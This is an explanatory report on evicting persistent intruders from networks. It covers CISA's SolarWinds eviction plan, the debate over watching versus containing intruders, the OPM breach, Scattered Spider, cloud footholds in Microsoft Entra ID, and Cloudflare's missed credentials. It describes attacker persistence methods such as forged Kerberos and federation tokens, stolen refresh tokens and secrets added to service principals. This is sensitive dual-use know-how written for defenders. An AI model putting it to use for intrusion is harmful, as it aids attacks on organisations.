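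A single reset of the krbtgt password doesn't cancel a ticket forged with the stolen key. Active Directory keeps the previous krbtgt password so that employees who logged in shortly before a change don't lose their access. If the stolen key is A, the first reset makes B the current key and A the previous one, so the domain controllers still accept tickets made with A. The second reset makes C the current key and B the previous one, and tickets made with A fail.

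CISA told agencies to finish the first reset before starting the second. This can take a long time in a large organisation because the new password has to reach every domain controller. If staff start the second reset too soon, some controllers may still have password A while others have C, and they will reject each other's tickets. Employees and servers then lose access, and the controllers may stop exchanging updates. Ordinary tickets last ten hours by default, so a quick second reset also cuts off people who logged in that morning.

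A golden ticket still works between the two resets. Its holder can act as a domain administrator and ask a domain controller for any account's secrets, including the new krbtgt key, and could do so again after the second reset if a connection made with the old ticket were still open. This is a strong reason to cut the internet connection first, because an intruder who can't reach the network can't use the forged ticket.

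In December 2020, CISA told agencies to do the double reset only after removing every known foothold. By May 2021, it had moved the reset ahead of deleting malware and rebuilding machines. CISA gives no reason. The disconnection probably made it acceptable to reset before the cleanup, and because the resets are slow, starting them early saves days offline. But a hidden program on a domain controller could copy key C while the network is offline and send it out after the reconnection. Although rebuilding that controller in step 6 would remove the program, a copy of the key stored on another machine would still work. No later step explicitly repeats the reset.

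### Why the other steps come where they do

CISA said that restarting a router might interrupt the krbtgt resets, so staff had to leave the network devices alone until the resets were complete. They could delete malware while they waited. In the cloud, they had to secure the administrator accounts before cancelling existing tokens, presumably because an intruder who still controlled an administrator account could obtain new ones.

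Rebuilding comes before the general password change, probably so that no compromised machine is left to copy the new passwords, as with the SharePoint keys. Dedicated workstations for administrators also come before the password change, so the new administrator passwords never have to pass through an ordinary office computer that might have malware on it.

The restart comes near the end because many changes in Active Directory reach a computer only when it is on and connected, and some take effect only after a restart. Computers also have their own Active Directory passwords, which they normally change every 30 days. CISA told agencies to shorten this to two or three days during the eviction, which would let most machines change their passwords before the network came back.

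Laptops were a problem because many employees worked from home in 2021, and a laptop at home can't receive changes from a network that has no internet connection. CISA called dealing with these laptops "especially tricky" and suggested confining them to a small, isolated part of the network until someone had checked them. Any machine that had not been through all the steps had to stay off the network.

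CISA allowed one exception to the full disconnection. An agency that could "authoritatively and comprehensively" identify the compromised machines and accounts could take only those offline. Few agencies could meet this standard, because they would need to have found every foothold that could reach the internet, and CISA noted that an intruder who has stolen many credentials often looks like an ordinary user.

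### Reconnecting and watching

After the last check, technical staff had to tell the agency's leaders which actions they had completed, which remained, and how much residual risk they thought there was, meaning the chance that a foothold was still there. CISA let the leaders decide whether to reconnect, based on their confidence in the work. It also warned that discoveries during the eviction might add new tasks, so an agency could complete its original list and still have work to do.

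Over the next 60 days, agencies had to tighten control of administrator accounts further. The remaining administrators had to move to dedicated workstations, and extra rights had to expire after a set time. CISA expected this to disrupt work and told agencies to plan for things to break. CISA presumably left these changes until after the reconnection because most agencies could not have stayed offline for another two months.

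Agencies also had to keep watching for the intruders in the hours, days and weeks after reconnecting, because the group had shown "extreme patience". The think tank's experience supports this advice. CISA recommended software that learns what administrators normally do and flags anything unusual, and wrote that such analysis is often the only way to notice an intruder who uses an organisation's own tools. An agency with poor records of normal behaviour would have had little to compare new activity with.

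Finally, agencies had to report to CISA what they had done, what they had left incomplete and how much risk they believed remained.

### Days offline and advice to leaders

CISA estimated that the network would need to be off the internet for three to five days. This doesn't include the investigation beforehand, which could take weeks, or the 60 days of hardening afterward. It is unclear how many agencies were offline that long, and GAO reports no actual figures.

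Two months earlier, in March, CISA had issued a one-page notice, *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), for the leaders who would have to approve an eviction at any organisation with signs of follow-on activity. CISA warned that the intruders might be "deeply burrowed" in such networks and that evicting them would be costly and complex. It advised leaders to weigh the severity of the break-in against the long-term risk of leaving the intruders in place, and to give technical staff whatever resources they needed. It also advised organisations without the right skills to consider hiring a firm that had evicted sophisticated intruders before.

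Under the notice, leaders had to choose between a visible disruption, several days without internet access, and the risk of continued spying that they might never detect. A leader might understandably prefer to do less. CISA could compel federal agencies to follow the plan, but it could only encourage companies and state governments to do so.

The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) reported an official's statement that the department had faced significant challenges in the 2021 financial year because it diverted resources to the SolarWinds response. This describes an indirect cost and is not enough to estimate the total cost.

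### Instructions without methods

CISA acknowledged that its guidance told agencies what to do but not how to do it. One item in the cloud step reads, in full, "Perform IdP review and eviction." Cleaning an identity provider (IdP), the system that verifies users' identities when they log in, could be a project in its own right. For much of the detail, CISA refers agencies to documents by Microsoft, FireEye and others. In 2025 it released a tool for drafting eviction plans, which provides some of the missing detail.

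Surprisingly, the list also omits the certificate that some organisations use to sign logins to Microsoft's cloud, even though CISA's own account of the campaign describes how the intruders stole it and forged logins with it. The stolen certificate plays much the same part in the cloud as the stolen krbtgt key plays inside the network. An agency would presumably have replaced the certificate if it followed the warning about reconstructing its identity systems, or the FireEye paper that CISA cites on securing the link to the cloud, but might not have if it only worked through the eleven steps.

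Some of the instructions are also outdated. CISA's 2021 plan, which responded to one group's known methods, recommended reloading trusted software on network devices and restarting them. In September 2025, CISA warned in an emergency directive on attacks against Cisco firewalls that the threat could persist through both restarts and system upgrades.

A larger difficulty is that completing the list can't prove that the intruders are gone. Step 11 has agencies check whether staff have done the tasks, kept unfinished machines off the network, installed patches and set up monitoring of the cloud. An agency could pass every check with a backdoor still in place. CISA wrote that every step was necessary for a full eviction, but that doesn't mean the steps together were enough. Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, described the aim more modestly in *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help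 Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*, writing that the guidance would "reduce the likelihood that a threat actor retains a foothold".

### What agencies reported

The public evidence on how agencies carried out the plan comes mainly from GAO, which relied on self-reports from 23 large civilian agencies. Five said they had seen anomalous activity on their networks and 14 said they had not. The other four either had no networks where it could have occurred or gave no answer. Eighteen said they had done a forensic analysis. Six said they could not collect enough data to work out what had happened.

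By August 2021, a few weeks after the deadline, eight agencies had reported completing the preparatory phase. Four had stopped there, which the rules allowed given what they had reported. The other four had completed the eviction phase or planned to, and all reported deviations from the instructions.

GAO does not describe the deviations. They may have been sensible, and CISA allowed them if agencies gave reasons. But CISA had also written that agencies had to complete every step in sequence to remove the intruders. Either some steps were less necessary than CISA claimed, or none of the four evictions fully met its standard. A CISA official told GAO that the agency was still reviewing the responses.

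I would worry more about the four that stopped early.

What an agency had to do to evict intruders depended on what it found, so a poor search could leave it with lighter requirements. GAO gives reasons to doubt that the searches were thorough. Of the 12 agencies that shared lessons from the SolarWinds and Exchange incidents, eight said that gaps in their network and log coverage had kept them from responding quickly. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days, and others kept none. When CISA issued its directive in December, even 180 days of logs would have gone back only to mid-June 2020, after SolarWinds had stopped offering the backdoored updates. CISA's rule about assuming the worst should have protected against missing evidence, but GAO does not report whether the four agencies applied it.

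The total of eight agencies also differs from the nine that the National Security Council official counted as compromised, and GAO does not explain why. The ninth may have been outside the group that GAO surveyed.

GAO wrote that CISA's work with agencies had provided "a degree of confidence" that the intruders had gone, but that they might still have undiscovered access. Outside checks on individual agencies are scarce. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Final Management Letter* (2021) covers the US stock-market regulator's compliance during the directive's first weeks, but the office withheld the findings because they contain sensitive details about the regulator's systems.

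In January 2026 CISA retired the SolarWinds directive along with nine others. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*, CISA had concluded that agencies had either fully implemented the required actions or now had to take them under a standing order to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit. That order does not address the footholds intruders leave behind.

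## Should defenders find every foothold before they act?

CISA's SolarWinds plan put the investigation before the main eviction, but responders have long disagreed about whether that order is safer. Some would watch the intruder quietly until they know every foothold, then remove them all at once. Others would start cutting off access as soon as they confirm a break-in, because the intruder keeps stealing while they watch.

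### The case for watching first

If defenders close one route while the intruder holds others, the intruder learns that somebody is looking. The intruder can then switch to a route the defenders don't know about, as Dark Halo did at the think tank.

The clearest official version of this argument is a joint advisory from the cyber-security authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its US number is AA20-245A, and the Canadian edition is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020). It tells responders to collect evidence first and then to choose repairs that don't reveal that they have noticed the intruder. It also lists mistakes that well-meaning administrators make in the first hours:

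- They reset the passwords they believe the intruder has stolen. The intruder probably has others, and may have the whole of Active Directory, in which case they can create new accounts or forge tickets.
- They block the intruder's control server. A replacement costs the intruder little, and the defenders lose sight of the traffic they were following.
- They look up the intruder's server or try to contact it, which can give the investigation away.
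- They clean a machine before anyone has copied its memory, which destroys evidence of what the intruder did there.

An intruder who realises they have been detected may hide their tracks or do something more damaging, such as setting off ransomware, the advisory's example. The advisory compares blocking one address after another to whack-a-mole, because defenders never learn which program was contacting each address or how that program got onto the network.

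The advisory does not say how long a team should wait, and waiting is hard to reconcile with its instruction to patch known flaws in internet-facing equipment immediately, starting with the one the intruder used. An intruder who tries that route again will find it closed and may well guess that they have been detected.

It also describes how a team that must not alert the intruder can reduce the stolen accounts' privileges without disabling them. If an intruder is using a database administrator's account, for example, staff could remove its access to the payroll records but leave the login working. The intruder might assume that the loss of access was a routine change. This works only for accounts that the team knows the intruder has, and an intruder with enough rights elsewhere could restore the access.

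CISA has since moved its notice of the advisory (CISA, 2020) to an archive of material that may not reflect current policy. That label applies to old notices in general, so it is weak evidence that CISA has changed its position on warning intruders.

### The case for acting at once

While defenders watch, an intruder can steal more passwords and install more footholds, so the list the defenders are trying to complete may grow. If the intruder is a criminal, defenders may have no time to compile a list. One criminal group can hand access to another in 22 seconds, and the second group may encrypt the files.

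The 2012 edition of NIST's incident guidance called delaying containment dangerous because an intruder could gain higher privileges or break into other systems. It allowed watching an intruder only in a sandbox, an isolated system where they can do no harm. It also warned that an organisation that knowingly leaves a compromised system running may be liable if the intruder uses it to attack someone else.

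The 2025 edition by Nelson and colleagues leaves most procedural detail of this kind to other documents. It treats containment and eradication as separate outcomes, so a team can contain an intruder before searching the rest of the network for footholds. This suggests containing early and removing thoroughly, but it doesn't settle how long a team may wait in a particular case.

Both sides therefore agree that the removal itself should be complete. They disagree about when to begin containment, which is hard to do without the intruder noticing. Containing the intruder early risks provoking a reaction, but waiting leaves them free to act in the meantime.

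### The second intruder at the Office of Personnel Management

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) manages the federal government's civilian workforce, and in 2014 it also held the files from background investigations for security clearances. It watched an intruder for about two months and then removed them in one operation, much as the five-country advisory would later recommend. The main account is a 241-page report by the Republican staff of a House committee, summarised in the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016).

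On March 20, 2014, the Department of Homeland Security's emergency team, US-CERT, told OPM that someone was taking data out of its network, according to Krebs on Security (2016). *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack* (Tucker, 2016) reports that the data was leaving between 10 pm and 10 am. OPM decided to let the intruder stay while it studied their movements with help from the FBI, the National Security Agency and others. Officials believed the intruder was confined to a part of the network without personnel data, according to *The OPM hack explained* (Fruhlinger, 2018), so the risk probably seemed small.

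Even so, the monitoring had a drawback. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) records that while it was under way the intruder, whom the report calls Hacker X1, took documents about the systems that held the background investigations. A witness who had worked on the response said the documents would make an attacker more familiar with how the systems fitted together, and that some might contain account and machine names.

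On May 7, another intruder, whom the report calls Hacker X2, logged in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations. X2 then installed malware and created a backdoor, and nobody noticed. OPM did not yet require a second proof of identity, so a stolen username and password were enough to log in.

X1, meanwhile, was getting close to the background investigations. When OPM saw X1 load keystroke loggers onto several database administrators' workstations, officials decided to act. Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of information security operations, told the investigators that "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone" and that the danger now was leaving the intruder in too long. On May 27, OPM removed X1 in an operation it called the "Big Bang". Staff reset administrative accounts, created new accounts for users whose accounts X1 had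 compromised, and took the compromised systems offline.

The operation expelled X1, and OPM was confident that it had solved the problem. But X2 had by then been inside the network for 20 days, and it kept its access.

| Date | What X2 did after the Big Bang |
|---|---|
| June 2014 | Opened a remote desktop session to sensitive servers, and reached the mainframe that held the background investigations by June 23 |
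| July and August 2014 | Copied the background investigation files |
| December 2014 | Copied 4.2 million personnel records, after moving through OPM's network to an Interior Department data centre |
| March 2015 | Copied fingerprint data |

On April 15, 2015, nearly 11 months after the Big Bang, OPM reported suspicious traffic to US-CERT. A security engineer examining encrypted connections had found one to opmsecurity.org, a domain OPM did not own. Someone had registered it under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's alter ego. The file making the connection looked like part of McAfee's security software, which OPM did not use.

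OPM then installed a detection tool from the security company Cylance on about 13,000 machines. Stuart McClure, Cylance's president, told Dark Reading (2016) that the tool found more than 2,000 pieces of malware. X2 had taken the records of 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them.

When the committee's report came out, OPM's acting director, Beth Cobert, responded in *Report on Cyber Intrusions at OPM* (Cobert, 2016). She wrote that the committee's report did not fully reflect where the agency now stood and that OPM disagreed with many aspects of it. Most of her reply lists improvements, such as stronger login checks, new security staff and a replacement for the old application system, and she does not dispute that the Big Bang missed an intruder.

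The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, refused to support the report, which he called "contrary to the facts we found during our investigation". In a statement quoted by Dark Reading, he said that nobody, including the intelligence agencies, had detected the intruders until OPM's advanced tools caught them. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) put more of the blame on weak requirements for contractors. The stolen KeyPoint credentials support this, though OPM was responsible for accepting a password alone.

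### Whether a longer watch would have found X2

Watching X1 for longer probably would not have exposed X2. OPM missed X2 during the 20 days that both were in the network, even though it had expert help and was paying close attention. The team was following X1, which would have led it to X2 only if their paths crossed. The committee concluded that the two were probably connected and perhaps coordinated, with similar methods and the same target, so the team could also have mistaken traces of X2 for more of X1's activity.

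OPM also lacked the tools. It testified to Congress that it could detect the earlier intrusions once its security upgrades had matured in the spring of 2015. Had it waited for those upgrades, X1 would have spent ten more months inside, with keystroke recorders on the database administrators' machines. A delay of a few weeks might have worked better, because X2 became more active in June, when a team on high alert could perhaps have spotted the remote desktop session. But X1 might have reached the files before then.

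Jason Chaffetz, the committee's chairman, argued instead that OPM could have prevented further damage if it had secured its data in March 2014 and then "pulled the plug". An eviction in March would have ended X1's theft of documents sooner, although Chaffetz also said that the intruders already had a "roadmap" of the network by then. But unless OPM had also replaced contractors' passwords, the KeyPoint credentials would still have worked, and X2 could still have logged in on May 7.

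Two-factor login would have made more difference than either choice of date, but only if OPM had put it in place before May 7, 2014, when X2 still needed the stolen password. The report claims that the two-factor login OPM adopted in early 2015 would have prevented the intruder's continued access, but X2 took the fingerprints in March 2015, and Fruhlinger says OPM had introduced it by then. A backdoor that is already running can open its own outside connection without going through the login check.

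OPM's worst mistake may have been treating the Big Bang as the end of the intrusion. X2 did not start copying the background investigations until July, so OPM had at least a month to search the rest of the network. Its security team had asked in 2014 for the Cylance tool that later exposed the malware, but the IT department refused. Nobody can be sure the tool would have caught X2 in June 2014, but a search then would have had a better chance than more monitoring, and X1 would already have been gone.

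These judgements rest on an incomplete record. OPM logged so little that the country will never know for certain everything the intruders took, according to a passage of the report in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

### Intruders who reversed the repairs

OPM's intruders were spies who wanted to go unnoticed. *Not a SIMulation* (2022), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a campaign by a very different group, known as Scattered Spider, against telephone companies and outsourcing firms. The group apparently wanted access to mobile carriers' networks. In two of the cases CrowdStrike investigated, it carried out SIM swapping, in which criminals move a victim's phone number to a SIM card they control to receive the victim's calls and texts.

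These intruders typically worked in a victim's systems every day, according to Commsrisk. SecurityWeek reports that in many cases they got into the console that manages multi-factor authentication and registered their own devices to accounts whose passwords they had stolen. They also installed a range of legitimate remote-management programs. When a company responded slowly, they added more ways back in or re-enabled disabled accounts.

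Suppose a company's staff find three stolen accounts on Monday and disable them one at a time over the next two days. The intruder still controls an administrator account that the staff haven't found, and uses it to re-enable the first account while they are working on the third. The staff may not check the first account again because their records show it as closed. Despite the staff's work, the intruder ends the week with the same access as before and knows what the staff are looking for.

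In every case that CrowdStrike investigated, the intruders' activity stopped sooner when the victim took drastic measures sooner, according to a passage that SecurityWeek quotes. This is weaker evidence for acting quickly than it sounds, because companies that can take drastic measures early are probably better prepared in other ways, and CrowdStrike sells incident response services. An end to visible activity also doesn't prove that the last foothold is gone.

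The reversals show why partial responses fail, but they support both sides of the dispute. Acting quickly helped, though the companies that got into trouble had also acted, only piecemeal. The five-country advisory likewise warns against resetting only a few passwords. Secrecy was less valuable against Scattered Spider, however, because an intruder who is undoing the defenders' work already knows they are responding.

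### When waiting is worth the risk

As a rough rule, another day of watching is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of missing a foothold by enough to outweigh the damage the intruder can do that day.

Suppose a missed foothold would cost an organisation $10 million, and its investigators expect another week of watching to reduce the chance of missing one from 40% to 30%. The week is then worth 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. If the intruder is a spy who takes information worth $50,000 a day, the week costs $350,000, and the team should keep watching. If the intruder is a criminal with a 3% chance each day of launching a ransomware attack that would cost $20 million, the chance of an attack within the week is 1 − 0.97⁷, or about 19%. The week then has an expected cost of about $3.8 million, and the team should act now.

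The figures are invented, and real teams would have to guess at most of them. The calculation also leaves out the value a government may place on learning a spy's methods. Still, the calculation explains why experienced responders can give opposite advice and both be right about the cases they have in mind. The intruder's aim largely determines the damage per day, and a team may not know it. Someone quietly collecting passwords could be a spy, or a criminal preparing to encrypt the whole network within days.

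An intruder's aims and opportunities also change. X1 was a modest danger while OPM believed it was far from the personnel data, and a serious one after the keystroke recorders appeared. A team that chooses to watch should therefore prepare the removal and agree on the events that will trigger it. OPM did roughly this and probably stopped X1 in time.

Watching is useful only while it still reveals something, which depends on what the team can see. OPM's monitoring told it more about X1 but apparently did nothing to reduce the chance of missing X2, however long it lasted. If a week goes by without a new foothold, a team can't easily tell whether it has found them all or its tools can't detect the rest. One way to check is to look somewhere new while the watch continues, for instance by installing detection software on servers that have none.

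The last condition is whether the team can cut off everything it knows about at once. If replacing the service accounts takes three weeks, the intruder will see the work begin and have time to respond. The team should use the watching period to prepare. If it can't remove everything together, it should probably first regain control of the administrator accounts and the system that manages logins, so that the intruder can't reverse its changes.

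### Cutting the connection first

Disconnecting the whole network from the internet removes much of the conflict between the two positions. An intruder on the outside can no longer steal data or send commands, so the defenders gain little by rushing. It also doesn't matter much whether the intruder notices, because they can't use another foothold or switch an account back on. The team can investigate for as long as the organisation can tolerate being offline. CISA's ordered steps relied on this disconnection. Leaving the machines switched on also preserves the evidence in memory that the five-country advisory warns could be lost.

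The disconnection has to be complete, because a forgotten link to a service provider would leave the intruder connected and aware that defenders had noticed. Cloud accounts are a larger gap, since an intruder with a working login can reach them from anywhere, even when the organisation's own internet line is cut.

Malicious programs already inside a network can also do harm on their own. NIST's 2012 guidance describes one that regularly contacts another computer. If containment breaks the connection, the program overwrites or encrypts the data on its host's hard drive. Ransomware could start at a set time. Teams that suspect either would have to protect the backups first and isolate machines from one another, not just from the internet.

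For many organisations, the main obstacle is disruption. A hospital or a bank may be unable to work without outside connections for the three to five days that CISA estimated, and its leaders may resist disconnecting because of a single suspicious file. They could instead disconnect only the most valuable systems, such as the database the intruder appears to want. This protects the data while the team keeps watching the rest of the network, although the intruder may notice that the database is offline.

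Disconnecting a network also doesn't reveal footholds. If OPM had taken its whole network offline in May 2014, neither intruder could have moved through it or stolen anything during that time. X2's backdoor would still have been there when the network came back, unless the staff had used the time to search or rebuild the machine it was on.

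## How do intruders keep access to cloud accounts after passwords are changed?

Defenders who suspect an intruder in a cloud tenant usually start by changing passwords. This stops an intruder who has only a password, but a tenant has at least six other kinds of foothold, and most do not depend on the password.

In a Microsoft tenant, Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory) checks logins and stores the permissions of people and applications. The table's first row relies on Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*, and much of the rest on its *Recovering from systemic identity compromise*. That guide does not state which repairs the last two footholds survive, so those entries are inferences from the fact that neither foothold depends on a password or a login session.

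| Foothold | What it is | Repairs it survives | Where a defender can see it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen session or refresh token | A copied login that its holder can keep renewing | Some password changes, depending on how the user signed in | Sign-in log, as logins from unusual places | Revoking all the user's sessions, then ending those that applications keep themselves |
| OAuth grant | Permission for an application to use the organisation's data | Password changes, two-factor login, rebuilt computers | Audit log, under "Consent to application" | Withdrawing the permission or permanently deleting the application |
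| Secret added to a service principal | The intruder's own key to a trusted application | Every change to users' passwords and sessions | Audit log of application changes, and a separate log of application sign-ins | Removing every old secret and certificate, then changing whatever the application could read |
| Changed federation trust or stolen signing key | The means to forge proof that any user has logged in | Password changes, often two-factor login | Audit log, under "Set domain authentication", if the trust has changed | Ending the trust, or replacing the signing certificate twice |
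| Newly enrolled MFA device | The intruder's phone or app, registered as a user's second proof of identity | Password resets, revoked sessions | The user's list of login methods | Removing the device and correcting the contact details |
| Mailbox rule or delegated permission | Automatic forwarding, or another account's right to read the mail | Password resets, revoked sessions | The settings of each mailbox | Deleting each rule and permission |

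### Tokens that outlive a password

When an employee signs in to a mail program, Entra ID gives the program two tokens. The access token opens the mailbox and lasts about an hour. The refresh token can't open the mailbox, but the program exchanges it for a new access token whenever the old one expires, without asking the employee for anything. A refresh token lasts 90 days in most applications, and each exchange also produces a new one, so an intruder who copies a refresh token can stay signed in for as long as they keep renewing it. The employee is unlikely to notice, because an exchange does not cancel the older token and her own program still works.

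Whether a password change ends this access depends on how the employee signed in and how the password was changed. If she typed her password to sign in, changing it cancels the tokens. If she signed in another way, such as with a fingerprint, the tokens still work after she changes her password or an administrator resets it in the Azure portal, one of Microsoft's management websites. An administrator reset in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre cancels those tokens, but browser cookies from that kind of login still work. Password expiry does not cancel tokens or cookies.

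An administrator can cancel all of these at once with the "Revoke sessions" button. Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026) records that Microsoft added the button to its emergency instructions in June 2026. Until then, the instructions had relied on typed commands. Staff first disable the account, then press the button. Topedia's *Microsoft Entra* explains that the button resets a date stored on the account. Entra ID then accepts only refresh tokens and cookies issued since that date.

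One gap in revocation is the access token the intruder already holds. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) says that access tokens cannot be revoked, so the intruder may have up to another hour. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation lets some applications reject such a token almost immediately, but others accept it until it expires.

The other gap can last much longer. Many websites check a user's identity with Entra ID once and then issue their own session cookie. Entra ID can't cancel that cookie, and some sites don't check with Entra ID again while it is valid. An intruder who has copied an employee's cookie for a payroll website could stay in the payroll system after staff have disabled the employee's Microsoft account. To remove the intruder, someone has to end the session in the payroll system itself.

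Guests from other organisations are another exception, because only their home organisation can cancel their refresh tokens.

### Applications with their own access

An OAuth grant lets an application use an organisation's data without anybody's password. Microsoft's playbook for compromised applications describes two ways intruders obtain one. The first is consent phishing, in which the victim follows a link, signs in and approves a request from an application that looks harmless. Two-factor login is no use against this method because the login page is genuine, according to CISA's *Remove Malicious Enterprise Applications and Service Account Principals* (2025). In the second, an intruder who already controls an administrator's account creates an application in the tenant and gives it whatever permissions they want.

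Some grants allow an application to act only on behalf of the user who approved it. If the application runs on a web server, its refresh tokens still work after that user changes her password. Revoking all her sessions cancels the tokens, but the grant remains, so the application can get new ones the next time she signs in to it. Other grants give the application rights of its own, such as reading every mailbox in the organisation. Changing users' passwords or revoking their sessions does not affect these rights.

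An administrator can restore a deleted application for 30 days unless someone has also purged it from the list of deleted items. An intruder who still has administrator rights could do the same. Microsoft advises staff who only disable an application, or delete it without purging it, to set up an alert in case it comes back.

An intruder can also take over an application that the organisation already trusts. Applications sign in under a service principal, using a secret or certificate instead of a password, and one application can have several secrets or certificates. Microsoft warns that intruders look for an application that can read any user's mail and add their own secret to it. The application keeps working with its original secret, and no unfamiliar name appears in the list of applications.

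In a fraud case Microsoft described, an intruder searched a mailbox for messages about payments and invoices, then used the same account to create an application and add credentials to it. Closing the account would not have removed the application.

Logins made with an application's secret are easy to overlook because Entra ID lists them in a separate log from those of human users, according to Practical 365's *Detecting Midnight Blizzard using Microsoft Sentinel*. The secret can be attached to either the application's registration or its service principal, so staff who check only one may leave the intruder's secret working. Microsoft's procedure is to list every secret and certificate in both places, add a new one, and remove all the old ones.

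Staff must then replace the passwords and keys that the application could read in Key Vault, Microsoft's storage service for secrets. They start with the secrets that anyone retrieved through the application, then replace the others in the same vaults, and finally those in the organisation's remaining vaults. These steps can interrupt the business, so Microsoft suggests first blocking the application from signing in while staff find out who depends on it.

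### Forged logins

Some organisations use one of their own servers to check the logins of employees who use cloud services, an arrangement called federation. The server often runs Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS). It checks the employee's password and issues a signed statement, called a login assertion, that she has logged in. Entra ID checks the signature against a certificate it has on file and lets her in.

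An intruder who steals the signing key can forge an assertion for any user without knowing any passwords, as the SolarWinds intruders did. An intruder with enough rights in the tenant can instead change its federation settings to accept assertions signed with the intruder's own key. Either kind of assertion can include a claim that the user has already passed a two-factor check.

Changing the settings leaves an entry in the audit log, but using a stolen key changes nothing in the tenant. Microsoft's recovery guide says that forging assertions leaves no traces, but it suggests ways to look for forged ones. Entra ID may flag the resulting sign-in as suspicious, for example if the user appears to have crossed the world in an hour. Staff can also search for sign-ins where the only evidence of a two-factor check is a claim in the assertion, then see whether their server is set up to make such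 claims.

Staff must replace a stolen AD FS signing certificate twice to lock the intruder out, much as they must reset the krbtgt password twice. Entra ID keeps accepting the previous certificate for a while so that routine replacements don't interrupt logins. Staff must regain control of the AD FS server before replacing the certificate, or the intruder can copy the new key. Microsoft considers it safer to end the federation and have Entra ID check logins itself, though this requires careful planning.

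### Devices and mailboxes

An intruder who has signed in as an employee may register their own phone as the employee's second proof of identity, as Scattered Spider did. After a password reset, the phone alone is of little use because the intruder still needs the new password. But many organisations let employees reset a forgotten password by proving their identity with a phone or another email address. If the intruder's details are registered for this purpose, they might be able to reset the password themselves. This is probably why Microsoft tells responders to check the contact details for password resets as well as those for two-factor login.

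An intruder who has changed a mailbox's settings may keep receiving its mail without logging in again. For example, a rule on the mail server can forward every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address. Forwarded mail could also include password-reset links for other services. Delegated permissions allow one account to open another's mailbox. If an intruder who controls a junior employee's account gives it access to the director's mail, resetting the director's password does not end that access.

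Microsoft's guide lists other settings to review, including folder permissions and the phones allowed to synchronise with each mailbox, which Dark Halo used. It also covers the ApplicationImpersonation right, which lets its holder act as the owner of other people's mailboxes. Nearly all of these settings apply to individual mailboxes, so a check of the tenant's general settings would miss them. An organisation with thousands of employees needs a script to check them.

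### Why tokens come last

In its SolarWinds plan, CISA put repairing accounts and applications that have administrator rights before revoking Microsoft 365 tokens. In 2025, it similarly instructed readers to revoke refresh tokens after issuing new AD FS certificates. CISA doesn't explain the order in either case, but the likely reason is that revocation affects only tokens that already exist.

If staff revoke tokens before replacing a stolen signing key, the intruder can get back in. For example, staff revoke everyone's tokens at 9:00, which signs the intruder out. At 9:10 the intruder forges a login as the finance director and receives a new refresh token. By noon staff have replaced the signing certificate twice, so the intruder can't forge any more logins. But the refresh token was issued after the revocation, so Entra ID will probably keep renewing it, and the intruder can still read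 the finance director's mail.

If staff replace the certificate before revoking the tokens, every token the intruder has was issued before the revocation, and the intruder cannot get another. An access token the intruder already has may still work for up to an hour.

Revoking tokens before changing the password is a worse mistake when the compromised account belongs to an administrator. The intruder can sign in again with the unchanged password and add a secret to an application. Revoking users' tokens a second time would not affect that secret.

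CISA's other cloud steps also protect administrator rights first. Agencies had to create administrator accounts that existed only in the cloud and check that no account from the internal network had administrator rights in the tenant. Otherwise, an intruder still in the internal network could use an account with those rights to undo the work in the cloud.

The prescribed order leaves the intruder signed in while staff repair the administrator accounts, so the intruder could notice the work and respond. Microsoft's playbook says that if administrator credentials may be compromised, staff should coordinate blocking applications with the rest of the eviction so that every route closes at the same time. In practice, they can prepare most of the changes in advance, make them quickly in the right order, and then check the audit log for anything the intruder added in the meantime. They could also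 revoke tokens at both the start and the end. The early revocation would warn the intruder and make every employee sign in twice, but it would not interfere with the later one.

### Four credentials that Cloudflare left unchanged

None of these repairs helps with a credential that staff leave off the list. In October 2023 intruders broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other organisations, and obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare, one of its customers. Cloudflare set out to replace them all, and out of thousands it missed one token and three service accounts. Three of its executives, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, describe what each could open:

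- The token belonged to Moveworks, an outside service, and gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which held its internal wiki and its bug database, Jira.
- An account for another outside application, Smartsheet, had administrator rights in Jira.
- A third credential opened Bitbucket, where Cloudflare stored its source code.
- The last was for an Amazon cloud environment that had no customer data and no connection to Cloudflare's global network.

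Staff had left all four credentials alone because they wrongly believed nobody was using them. Even if they had been right, that was a poor reason. Replacing a credential is risky mainly when something depends on it, so staff can disable an unused one with almost no disruption.

The intruder began probing on November 14, nearly four weeks after the Okta break-in. They could not log in through Cloudflare's Okta page or its customer dashboard, but the Amazon account worked. On November 15 they used the Moveworks token to get through Cloudflare's gateway and the Smartsheet account to enter the Atlassian system. They searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token". They opened only 202 of its roughly 194,000 pages and 36 of more than two million Jira tickets, including some about replacing secrets, bypassing two-factor login and Cloudflare's own response to the Okta breach.

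On November 16 the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create a new user that looked like an ordinary employee, and added it to several groups. The new user gave them a way in that would outlast the Smartsheet account. From November 17 they mostly stayed away, apart from what seem to have been brief checks that their access still worked.

They returned on November 22 and installed Sliver, a program for controlling a computer remotely that both security testers and attackers use. They then tried and failed to reach a server in a São Paulo data centre that Cloudflare had not yet opened. Over the next day they looked at 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to the Atlassian server. Most dealt with backups, the global network, remote access or how Cloudflare manages identities. Cloudflare couldn't tell whether the copies had left its network, so it assumed they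 had.

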